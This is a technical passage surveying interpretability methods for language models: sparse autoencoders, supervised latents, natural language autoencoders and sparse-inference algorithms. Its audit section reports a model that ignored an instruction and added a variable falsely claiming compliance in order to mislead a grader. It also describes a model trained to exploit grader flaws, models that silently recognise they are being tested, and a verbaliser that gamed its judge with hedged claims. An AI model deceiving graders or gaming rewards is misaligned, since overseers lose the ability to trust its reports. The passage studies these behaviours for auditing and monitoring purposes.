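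For absorption, the score is mainly at fault. A latent's label is based on passages where the latent fired, which leaves out the exceptions. The few passages used to test the label are also unlikely to include them. Suppose a latent should fire on animals, which appear in 1% of passages, but misses birds, which make up a tenth of those. A random passage then has a one in 1,000 chance of containing the exception, and a test with ten random passages will include one about 1% of the time. A better judge wouldn't solve this, since the one Jin and colleagues used already agreed with human annotators on 97% of predictions.

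A bad dictionary can also get a high score. In the C2R experiments, the version without the factor ρ² scored highest, at 0.987, but it damaged the model's predictions almost four times as much as BatchTopK did. A dictionary can apparently raise its score by representing less. The results for the reweighted SAEs therefore also call for caution, since the score is the main evidence for them on language models.

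An unchanged interpretability score still matters. The absorption test covers only first letters, a feature chosen because it's easy to check, and a method could fix absorption there without making most latents easier to understand. Temporal SAEs lost four points on Pythia-160M, though the scores of individual latents varied far more than that. The best evidence that the structural changes matter comes from the intervention tests, where C2R and Matryoshka SAEs both scored at least about three times as high as BatchTopK. An interpretability score could detect the same improvement only if the test included passages where the feature is present but the latent doesn't fire.

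## Putting human concepts or language into training

These constraints barely change the interpretability score. An alternative is to train on the score itself, but researchers seldom do this, partly because the score gives no useful gradient and takes too long to compute at every training step.

Reinforcement learning can optimise a score that has no gradient by sampling several outputs, scoring them and making the better ones more likely. However, it would not reduce the computation required, and it would reward any trick that raises the score. For example, a dictionary could have one latent for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, which fires whenever that token is the current one. A judge could predict every latent perfectly from labels such as "the token 'bridge'", but the latents would only repeat text that the reader can already see. A reconstruction term in the loss would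 discourage this, to a degree that depends on how heavily the researcher weights each term.

Researchers can bring human concepts or language into training either by choosing labels first and training latents to match them, or by replacing the sparse code with words. Neither method requires grading a whole dictionary at every step.

### Reserving latents for named concepts

Once a person has chosen the concepts and labelled the training examples, latents can be trained to match the labels by gradient descent on an ordinary classification loss. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first trains an SAE without labels. It then trains the SAE further with a few latents reserved for named concepts, while the remaining "free" latents still reconstruct everything else.

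Their main experiment used a GPT-2 model that they had finetuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Each person had six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The SAE encoded the activation at the last token of a question such as "Where did Thomas Heath Stafford go to college?", just before the model answered. It had 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones. After 100 passes through the data without labels, it trained for 500 more on

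loss = reconstruction error + 0.001 × sparsity + alignment + 0.01 × decorrelation + 0.5 × value

- The sparsity term is an L1 penalty on the free latents only.
- The alignment term treats the six reserved latents as the outputs of a classifier. If their values are s₁ to s₆ and the question is about relation r, the term is −log[exp sᵣ / (exp s₁ + … + exp s₆)]. It equals 1.79 when all six values are the same and 0.03 when the correct latent is at 5 and the others are at 0.
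- The decorrelation term adds up the squared covariances between reserved and free latents, to stop the free latents from encoding the relation as well.
- The value term measures how badly a small network predicts the first token of the answer from the relevant reserved latent alone.

At layer 6, the correct reserved latent was the most active of the six on every test question. For wordings absent from training, such as "alma mater" in place of "college", it was the most active 91% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers could also use the latents to change the model's answers. When asked for one person's birth date, the model answered 24 March 1964, but when the researchers added twice the "university" direction to the activation, it answered "Wesleyan University". Such swaps produced the correct new answer for the person in 84.7% of trials according to the detailed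 results, though the paper's abstract gives 94.8%. The success rate fell to 54% at half that strength and 23% at five times it.

Without the alignment term, the correct latent was chosen no more often than chance, and only 5% of swaps worked. Without decorrelation, the correct latent was still chosen on 69% of newly worded questions, but again only 5% of swaps worked, presumably because the free latents had come to encode part of the concept. Skipping the unsupervised stage hardly affected the reserved latents but made the free latents far more redundant.

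Yang and colleagues say that the value term makes each reserved latent predict the answer as well as the type of question. But the final value loss was about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 3% for the correct first token. So the "university" latent indicates that the question is about a university but carries little information about which one.

### How many latents a concept is spread over

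To measure how widely the SAE spreads a concept, Yang and colleagues average each latent's value over all questions about that concept and divide by the total, which gives every latent a share bₖ. The effective number of latents is then

exp(−Σ bₖ log bₖ)

This measure is 1 if a single latent has the whole share and n if n latents have equal shares. A split of 90% and 10% between two latents gives 1.38. AlignSAE scored close to 1 from the middle layers onwards, while an ordinary SAE scored in the hundreds or thousands.

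The comparison is less impressive than it looks. The paper defines the sum over only the six reserved latents, so it can't exceed 6, and the ordinary SAE's scores must come from a much larger set. The measure also counts latents that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose an ordinary SAE had a perfect "birth city" latent and 200 latents that fired equally strongly on every question. It would score 201, even though the concept could be found in a single latent.

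### The same idea for images

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies supervision to vision models, using labels for whether a concept is present and where it is. For concepts such as "beard" or "eyes", a vision-language model judges whether each image contains the concept, and a segmentation model marks the region. An encoder learns to predict both from the vision model's activations. The researchers then freeze this encoder and train a decoder to reconstruct the activations from the predicted concepts. Finally, they train 36 free latents with an L1 penalty to reconstruct what the concepts leave out.

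The named concepts therefore come first and the free latents afterwards, the reverse of AlignSAE's order. There is also no decorrelation term, so the free latents can repeat a concept that the frozen part already reconstructs, although this would do little to reduce the reconstruction error.

Ding and colleagues tested localisation on photographs of faces by dividing the reconstruction error in the background by the error in the face. Every named concept was facial, so a ratio above 1 means that the concepts captured the face better than its surroundings. The ratio was 1.40 to 1.47 at three early layers of the image classifier ResNet-18, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 for an older method that learns only from whether a concept is present. The researchers supplied the concepts' regions during training, so the result shows that the supervision worked. It does not show whether the classifier itself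 relies on a concept such as "beard". Mistakes by the two labelling models can also end up in the dictionary.

### Imposed and discovered concepts

If a user trains a dictionary to represent six chosen concepts, finding them there afterwards may reveal nothing about the model. Yang and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that the one-to-one match between latents and relations results from the supervised training and doesn't necessarily reflect how the model organises its representations.

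However, supervision can't match latents to relations if the activations lack that information. At layer 0, the same procedure picked the correct latent on only 24% of questions. The researchers also tried two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with 20 possible relations. Early in the language model's own training, the procedure picked the correct latent 38% of the time at the first step, and later in training it did so every time. Success therefore shows that the activation contains the relation in a form that a simple encoder can read. But an ordinary linear classifier shows the same thing, and one identified the relation almost perfectly on the two-step questions.

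It's harder to show that the model *uses* the relation in the form the latent represents it. On two-step questions, AlignSAE identified both relations every time, yet at most 7.9% of its swaps worked. This was better than the linear classifier's directions or an ordinary SAE, which reached 2.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the model's use of information from many earlier tokens, which a change at one token can't redirect. Even the successful one-step swaps push the activation harder than usual along a direction set by training, so they may work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

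Both papers reply that the free latents still allow discovery, since they can represent things that nobody named. For Concept-SAE, Ding and colleagues support this with four examples of meaningful free latents found by manual search. In AlignSAE, the loss can discourage such discoveries. Suppose GPT-2 has a single feature for "the answer is a city", active for both birth city and work city. A free latent for this feature would correlate with two reserved latents, and the decorrelation term would penalise it. The dictionary would then tend to omit this feature, even though finding it should make the user reconsider the six categories.

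Three experiments could settle more of this. Researchers could train ordinary SAEs, which use no labels, on the same activations from several random starts and check whether any latent ends up close to a supervised direction. They could also reserve a latent for an arbitrary category, such as "birth date or employer". If that latent matched its label and supported swaps as well as the "birth city" latent does, passing those two tests would not be evidence that the model has the concept. They could also remove a reserved latent's contribution at its natural strength and see whether only the answers to the relevant questions get worse.

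### Text in place of the sparse code

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid choosing the concepts in advance by using English as the code. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses two further copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, reads the description and produces an approximate activation. Each training step has four parts:

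1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, and the squared error, with a minus sign, becomes the description's reward.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions with above-average rewards.
4. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to get closer to the original activations.

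Reinforcement learning is necessary because words are discrete, so gradients can't pass from the reconstruction back through the text. The reward is still reconstruction, as in an SAE, so the text doesn't have to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs began to produce garbled text while their explained variance went up.

Two safeguards keep the text readable. Before reinforcement learning, the verbaliser and reconstructor train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. During reinforcement learning, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, a KL penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned from the summaries, so that it doesn't drift into a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Training on the summaries alone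 gives an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

On five tests with known answers, descriptions of activations from three Claude models became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore track progress in training but don't show that NLAs reveal anything beyond the text. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, reordered their points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

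Editing a description can also change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit references with mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and shifted the real activation along the difference between the two outputs. In about half the trials, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". Both words were close to the edited text, so a second prompt provided a better test. Its system instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

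The usual objection to reading activations in words is that a verbaliser can score well by rewriting the nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide some evidence against the objection in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that the model had but couldn't report reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, though, so some readers can find this information in the text.

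A further worry is that the content comes from Claude's summaries. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test on a Qwen model in which the experimenters altered Claude's prompt for writing the summaries. Reinforcement learning raised the descriptions' plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7% when training began from implausible ones, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% when training began from plausible ones. If this also holds for larger models, the reconstruction reward can't be relied on to correct implausible initial descriptions, and readers may be seeing Claude's guesses about how language models work.

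### Invented details and a reward for the truth

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. One described a passage on Korean history as mentioning a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never named. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to be used to check any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

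Anyone can check claims of this kind by rereading the passage. That method doesn't work for claims about what the model was planning, which may be wrong more or less often.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the verbaliser's invented claims by rewarding explanation quality, which comes close to optimising an interpretability score directly. A language model judged each description, and the verbaliser was rewarded for verifiably true claims and penalised for verifiably false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, a predictable way to game the judge because vague claims are hard to prove false. When they applied the reward for only 50 steps after 500 steps of normal training, the claims became substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected into the activations.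 The judge could assess only statements about the text, so the accuracy of statements about the model's reasoning remains unknown.

They also found that better reconstruction didn't always mean more useful text. All their measures improved in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer. A detail that matters to an auditor may contribute little to the squared error, in which case training rewards the verbaliser for describing something else.

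### Use in audits

Anthropic has used NLAs to investigate its own models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began, and in one case before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". This led the researchers to search for and find faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output did not mention any such aim.

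NLAs can also indicate when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed such recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that mentioned testing. A different sample size would give a different rate, so these percentages are best used to compare settings.

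The most direct comparison with SAEs comes from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An automated auditor then had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools, including SAEs. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. Both tools learned from general text, but the NLA had the advantage of starting as a copy of the altered model, whose weights already contained traces of the documents that had taught the motive. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention the motive.

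### Dictionary or description

An SAE takes far less compute to use than an NLA. Encoding an activation with an SAE takes one matrix multiplication and a threshold, whereas an NLA generates about 500 tokens with a full-sized language model. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript with an NLA would require generating about 5 million tokens. Training the NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs for the reinforcement learning stage alone.

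Some of this work can be avoided. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA loses little explained variance on lightly finetuned versions of the model it was trained on, so an auditor may not need a new one for each version. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* describes a harder test, which applied unchanged verbalisers to models that other researchers had finetuned to conceal a secret word. The verbalisers' descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27% of positions. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over several tokens. This helped to detect fabricated facts, which extended over a whole passage, but diluted the signal from a secret word that was most apparent at a single point.

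Dictionaries are also easier to check than NLAs. A latent is the same function of the activation every time, so a researcher can collect the passages where it fires and test one label on all of them. An NLA generates a new description each time, and researchers can't trace a particular claim to part of the activation. The verbaliser is a capable language model and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, which is much harder for an SAE's simple encoder.

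Text can express ideas that a dictionary has no direction for. If a dictionary lacks a direction for "this user's first language is really Russian", it can only suggest the idea through a combination of labels, while an NLA can write it out. An NLA may also recover information that isn't stored along linear directions. However, its description doesn't describe the geometry of the representations or the algorithm that uses them, and the model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

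The two methods can therefore be used in sequence. When Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and reported the correct answer, 491, NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum before calling the tool. The researchers then traced how individual SAE latents influenced the answer, and found that latents for "ends with 91", active while the model read the question, affected the reply more than the tool's result did.

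Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't verbalise and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier models without writing out its steps. Improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly is therefore more urgent. Incidents such as cyberattacks on real systems have also made it more important to work out why a model acted as it did.

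## Finding the active latents for a new activation

Computing the code of a new activation requires a rule for selecting one code from many, in addition to a trained dictionary. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so if a dictionary for it has 65,536 directions, infinitely many weighted sums of those directions equal the same activation, and each set of weights is a possible code. Two sensible rules can produce different lists of active latents from the same dictionary, and therefore different explanations.

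### One pass through the encoder

The SAE's own encoder usually finds the active latents, computing the code in a single pass. With 65,536 latents, this takes about 151 million multiplications.

Replacing BatchTopK's batch-wide cut-off with a fixed threshold after training can change which latents fire. Suppose a batch holds two activations and k is 2, so four values survive. The first activation has raw values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. If the second has 1.2, 1.1 and 0.3, the first keeps two latents. If the second has 1.5, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the first keeps only the latent at 0.9. The smallest surviving value is 0.6 in one batch and 0.8 in the other, so a threshold estimated from these two batches would be their average, 0.7. With a fixed threshold, the average number of active latents can differ from k. Text that produces higher raw values than the training data activates more latents.

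A threshold can't separate features whose directions overlap. Take two dictionary directions, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation (1, 0), which contains only the first. An encoder that projects the activation onto each direction gets 1 and 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.5, both latents fire. The reconstruction is (1.64, 0.48), which is far from the activation.

A trained encoder can avoid this mistake by using weights that differ from the dictionary directions. The weights (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) give raw values of 1 and 0 for the activation (1, 0), and 0 and 1 for the activation (0.8, 0.6). But this works only because there are as many dimensions as latents. With a third direction in the same plane, no choice of weights cancels all the overlaps.

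### Solving for the code

The alternative is to keep the dictionary, discard the encoder and search for a good code for each activation. Matching pursuit, the simplest such method, chooses one latent at a time:

1. Set the residual r equal to the activation, and start with an empty code.
2. Project r onto every direction and pick the latent with the largest projection.
3. Add that projection to the latent's value, and subtract the same amount of its direction from r.
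4. Repeat from step 2 until r is small enough or the code has reached its maximum length.

On the activation (1, 0), matching pursuit picks the first latent and gives it a value of 1. This explains the whole activation, so matching pursuit stops and the second latent doesn't fire.

Matching pursuit doesn't go back to correct earlier values. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.707, 0.707), and the activation is (1, 0.9). The diagonal has the largest projection, 1.34, and subtracting it leaves (0.05, −0.05). The algorithm then adds the first latent at 0.05, which leaves (0, −0.05), and it can't improve further if latents must be positive. But the same two latents could reconstruct the activation exactly, with values of 1.27 and 0.1. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit finds those values by solving a least-squares problem for all the chosen latents after every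 pick. Gradient pursuit approximates this with less computation. After each pick, it computes how the squared error changes with each chosen latent's value. It then moves all of those values together in the direction that reduces the error fastest, by the distance that reduces it most.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used gradient pursuit in their 2024 paper on Gated SAEs to compare dictionaries independently of their encoders. The gated dictionaries kept a small advantage over standard ones, so the gated design had improved the directions as well as removing shrinkage. Surprisingly, a dictionary trained with about 100 active latents often did better than one trained with about ten, even when both were limited to ten at test time.

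FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adjusts all the latents at once. It minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

for a fixed dictionary D, as follows:

1. Start with every latent at zero.
2. Project the residual x − Dz onto every direction, and add 1/L of each projection to the corresponding latent. L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the steps small enough to be stable.
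3. Subtract λ/L from every latent, and set any negative result to zero.
4. Move the code slightly further along its latest change, which speeds up convergence, and repeat from step 2 until the code settles.

Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation is (1, 0) and λ = 0.1. The first round of FISTA gives latent values of 0.50 and 0.39, so both latents are active. The second round gives 0.55 and 0.34. As the first latent accounts for more of the activation, less is left for the second to explain, and the values end at 0.9 and 0. FISTA finds the right latent but underestimates its value by 0.1, because the L1 penalty causes shrinkage here as it does in training. A researcher can correct this by refitting the active latents' values without the penalty.

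### When the sparsest code is wrong

All of these methods favor short codes, but the shortest code may not be the true one. With the earlier directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707) and the activation (1, 1), matching pursuit picks the diagonal with a value of 1.41 and stops with no error. FISTA also picks the diagonal, because its L1 penalty is proportional to 1.41 for the diagonal but to 2 for the other two latents together. If the model actually produced the activation by combining the first two features, both methods explain it incorrectly even though they reconstruct it perfectly.

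We can't tell from the activation alone which code is right, but knowing how common the features are would help. Suppose the features occur independently, the first two with probability 0.1 each and the diagonal one with probability 0.001. The first two then occur together without the third about 12 times as often as the third occurs alone, so the longer code, which uses the first two, is the better guess.

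Because of the same preference, careful inference can't undo absorption. A "snake" latent that has absorbed part of "starts with S" points exactly along the activation for "snake". Matching pursuit therefore selects only that latent, and the general "starts with S" latent stays inactive, as it does with the trained encoder.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is how much worse a fixed encoder's best codes are than the codes an unrestricted search could find for each input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap can't be zero for a standard SAE encoder when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. This holds even when the true code is recoverable in principle.

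An encoder without biases cannot recover every code perfectly when the activation has fewer dimensions than there are features. Suppose one could. For an activation that contains only feature 1 at a value of 1, latent 1's raw value would have to be 1. For an activation that contains only feature 2, it would have to be zero or negative, so that latent 1 is zero after the ReLU. Because the raw values are linear, latent 1's raw value when both features are present is the sum of these two numbers. That sum must also be 1, so latent 1's raw value on feature 2 alone must be exactly zero. The same argument applies to every pair of features, so each latent's raw value would have to depend only on its own feature, which requires at least as many dimensions as features.

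*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the recovery method can matter. With a million possible concepts and 100 active at once, recovery by a nonlinear search needs about 920 dimensions, while approximate recovery by a linear map needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors. An SAE's threshold also makes it somewhat more capable than a purely linear map.

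The theorem also rules out only an encoder that recovers every possible sparse code exactly, so an encoder may still do well on most activations. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, adding a hidden layer to the standard encoder improved the correlation with the true codes by nearly 10%, and iterative optimisation that started from the SAE's code did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which solves for each code during training too, beat the SAE by more than 10%.

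The pattern was different on a real model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of dictionary on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. GPT-4o then labelled 500 latents from each and used the labels to predict when the latents would fire. The median score for these predictions was about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and an iterative method, and 0.83 for an encoder with one hidden layer. The hidden-layer encoder runs in one pass, without a search, but needs about 11 times as many multiplications as the standard encoder. O'Neill and colleagues think their iterative method did badly because they hadn't optimised it for this scale, and they didn't test the newer TopK or JumpReLU encoders.

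An old argument for keeping the encoder simple is that a more powerful one might find features that the language model itself can't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since many rounds of attention and MLP computation have shaped the activation. Still, a neuron in the next layer that projects its input onto (0.8, 0.6) and fires above 0.5 would respond to the activation (1, 0) even though the second feature is absent, just as the simple encoder does. This false positive is part of the model's own computation, and matching pursuit would leave it out of the explanation. A search is better for finding which features make up an activation, but a simple projection may be closer to what the next layer responds to.

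### Training with matching pursuit

A dictionary trained with a one-pass encoder may not work well with another inference method, so Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built matching pursuit into training in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their MP-SAE uses a fixed number of pursuit steps as its encoder and learns the dictionary by reducing the error that remains after the last step.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so the next latent has to explain something else. Costa and colleagues expected this to suit certain hierarchies of concepts. In such hierarchies, a general concept such as "animal" and a specific one such as "bird" have perpendicular directions, while the directions of related specific concepts overlap. They tested this on 20 synthetic concepts in a two-level tree. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the specific concepts with the general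 ones. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but distorted the relations among concepts on the same level. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure as long as concepts on the same level didn't overlap too strongly.

On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. Its dictionary directions overlapped more than those of other SAEs overall, but the ones it used for any one activation overlapped less. The length of its code can also be changed after training, because an extra step never increases the error. HierarchicalTopK allows similar changes and encodes in one pass, but it doesn't guarantee that a longer code won't increase the error.

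Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a way to study hierarchical features rather than as a better SAE for general use. Matching pursuit is greedy, so an early wrong choice can affect all the later ones. Its assumptions also may not suit concepts that have no hierarchy.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) introduces ITDA, a method that needs neither an encoder nor gradient descent. ITDA goes through a dataset and reconstructs each activation by matching pursuit from the dictionary built so far. If the error is too large, it adds the activation to the dictionary as a new direction. This takes about 1% of the time and data that an SAE needs, so the researchers could build dictionaries for a model with 405 billion parameters on a single consumer GPU. ITDA's reconstructions are generally worse than an SAE's. Its directions may also be harder to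 label, because a stored activation contains everything the model represented at that token, not just one concept.

### A better search in the wrong dictionary

If the encoder were the main problem, researchers could improve existing SAEs just by replacing it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They held out certain combinations of features from training, so that a method which had merely learned which features usually occur together would fail on the test data. For each trained SAE, they compared three ways of finding the code:

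- the SAE's own encoder
- FISTA on the SAE's dictionary, starting from zero
- FISTA on the same dictionary, starting from the encoder's code

Neither version of FISTA recovered the true features much better than the encoder did. However, when FISTA used the true dictionary, a classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on the held-out combinations, even with 10,000 possible features. FISTA could therefore find the features when given the right dictionary, but the SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions.

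No search can find a latent for the true feature if the dictionary lacks that feature's direction. For example, suppose the feature lies along (1, 0), but the dictionary contains only (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The only way to write the activation (1, 0) exactly is as 0.625 times the first direction plus 0.625 times the second, and neither of those latents represents the feature.

This is compatible with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that optimisation gave the best codes, because they supplied the true dictionary in that test, and search helps when the directions are right. The encoder could still be partly responsible for a bad dictionary, since its errors during training affect how the directions change. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore also trained dictionaries with FISTA in place of the encoder. This worked well with up to 500 features, giving 92% accuracy on held-out combinations,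 compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. But at 10,000 features, the correlation between the recovered and true features fell to about 0.3. More data helped this method at small scale but did little for SAEs.

Training with FISTA helped only slightly on real activations. Across eight text classification datasets on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with codes from FISTA-trained dictionaries, 94.6% with TopK codes and 95.6% with raw activations. On Pythia-70M, they averaged 92.4% with codes from the FISTA-trained dictionaries and 92.2% with either TopK codes or raw activations. None of these datasets holds out combinations of concepts, so these tests can't show whether the failure on new combinations occurs in language models.

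### Explaining away

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) try to improve the search and the dictionary together. They acknowledge that earlier iterative methods had a mixed record on language models. Their co-author Chanin had trained MP-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, found that they reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs but were worse at detecting concepts, and advised against them as a first choice.

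Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. Each latent is either present or absent, and inference estimates the probability rᵢ that latent i is present. It works with the log-odds uᵢ = log[rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ)], which start from the latent's estimated overall frequency. If the noise in every dimension has variance 1, each log-odds value changes at the rate

dᵢ·x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ) rⱼ − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰)

where the sum runs over all the other latents j. The first term is the evidence for latent i in the activation. The second offsets it according to the length of the latent's direction, which is not fixed at 1 here. The third subtracts evidence that other latents already explain, and the last pulls the log-odds back towards a reference value uᵢ⁰.

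The third term produces explaining away, in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely. If two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the activation is (1, 0), the second latent starts with 0.8 units of evidence. The third term subtracts 0.8 × r₁, where r₁ is the probability that the first latent is active, so nearly all of that evidence disappears as r₁ approaches 1.

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a lawn that is wet from either rain or a sprinkler. Each cause has a prior probability of 0.1. Rain wets the lawn and the roof, while the sprinkler wets only the lawn. The table gives the probability of each cause for the same wet lawn, first when the roof reading is ambiguous and then when the roof is clearly wet. The one-pass encoder is the best one they could fit numerically.

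| Method | Rain, roof ambiguous | Sprinkler, roof ambiguous | Rain, roof wet | Sprinkler, roof wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| BeFOND | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| One-pass encoder | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The one-pass encoder can also lower the sprinkler's probability when the roof is wet, by giving the roof a negative weight. But that weight is the same for every input, while the right adjustment depends on whether the lawn is wet. When the lawn is dry, a wet roof should barely change the sprinkler's probability, because there is no wetness on the lawn to explain.

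Vafaii and colleagues prove this limit in general for data from a model of this kind. If a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's direction, no function of the form f(w·x + b) gives the exact probability of the feature for every activation. Such a function changes only when x moves along w. For two features, the true log-odds of the first increase fastest along

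d₁ + c(x)d₂

where the number c(x) depends on how uncertain the second feature is. The direction therefore varies from one activation to another, and no fixed w can match it.

The proposition covers ReLU, JumpReLU and gated encoders, and BatchTopK once it has a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on the raw values of all the others. The proposition doesn't give the size of the error or guarantee that BeFOND always does better. Vafaii and colleagues prove that a version with a fixed prior has an advantage when the features don't overlap too strongly. With stronger overlap, the search can settle on one of several competing explanations.

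The list of active latents also depends partly on how many steps BeFOND runs. After each step, the current probabilities become the new reference values, so the initial frequencies matter less and less. This is like observing the same activation repeatedly and counting it as new evidence each time.

### Learning rare features

BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. Under ordinary gradient descent, a latent's direction changes only when the latent is active, so a rare feature's direction improves slowly. In the synthetic benchmark that Vafaii and colleagues used, feature probabilities ranged from 0.4 to 0.0005, so the slowest directions would take at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, reduces this factor, but in a simplified analysis the factor is still at least 28, the square root of 800.

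BeFOND uses the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than its parameters. This rescales each update to compensate for how rarely the latent is active. Vafaii and colleagues prove that all directions then improve at the same rate if the model correctly predicts how often latents fire, alone and together, in the batch. In practice, these predictions are only approximately correct.

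The benchmark had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and every dictionary had 16,384 latents. The table gives the average correlation between learned and true directions, the F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of the features (1 is perfect), and the number of dead latents. Vafaii and colleagues also trained improved versions of the three ordinary SAEs, with measures to prevent dead latents and different sparsity settings.

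| Method | Match to true directions | Detection of rare features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, improved | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, improved | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, improved | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | fewer than 1 on average |

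BeFOND did best on every measure, but the improved training recipes closed most of the gap between one-pass SAEs and BeFOND in matching the true directions. Much of the apparent weakness of one-pass SAEs therefore came from their training. Each improved version was run only once.

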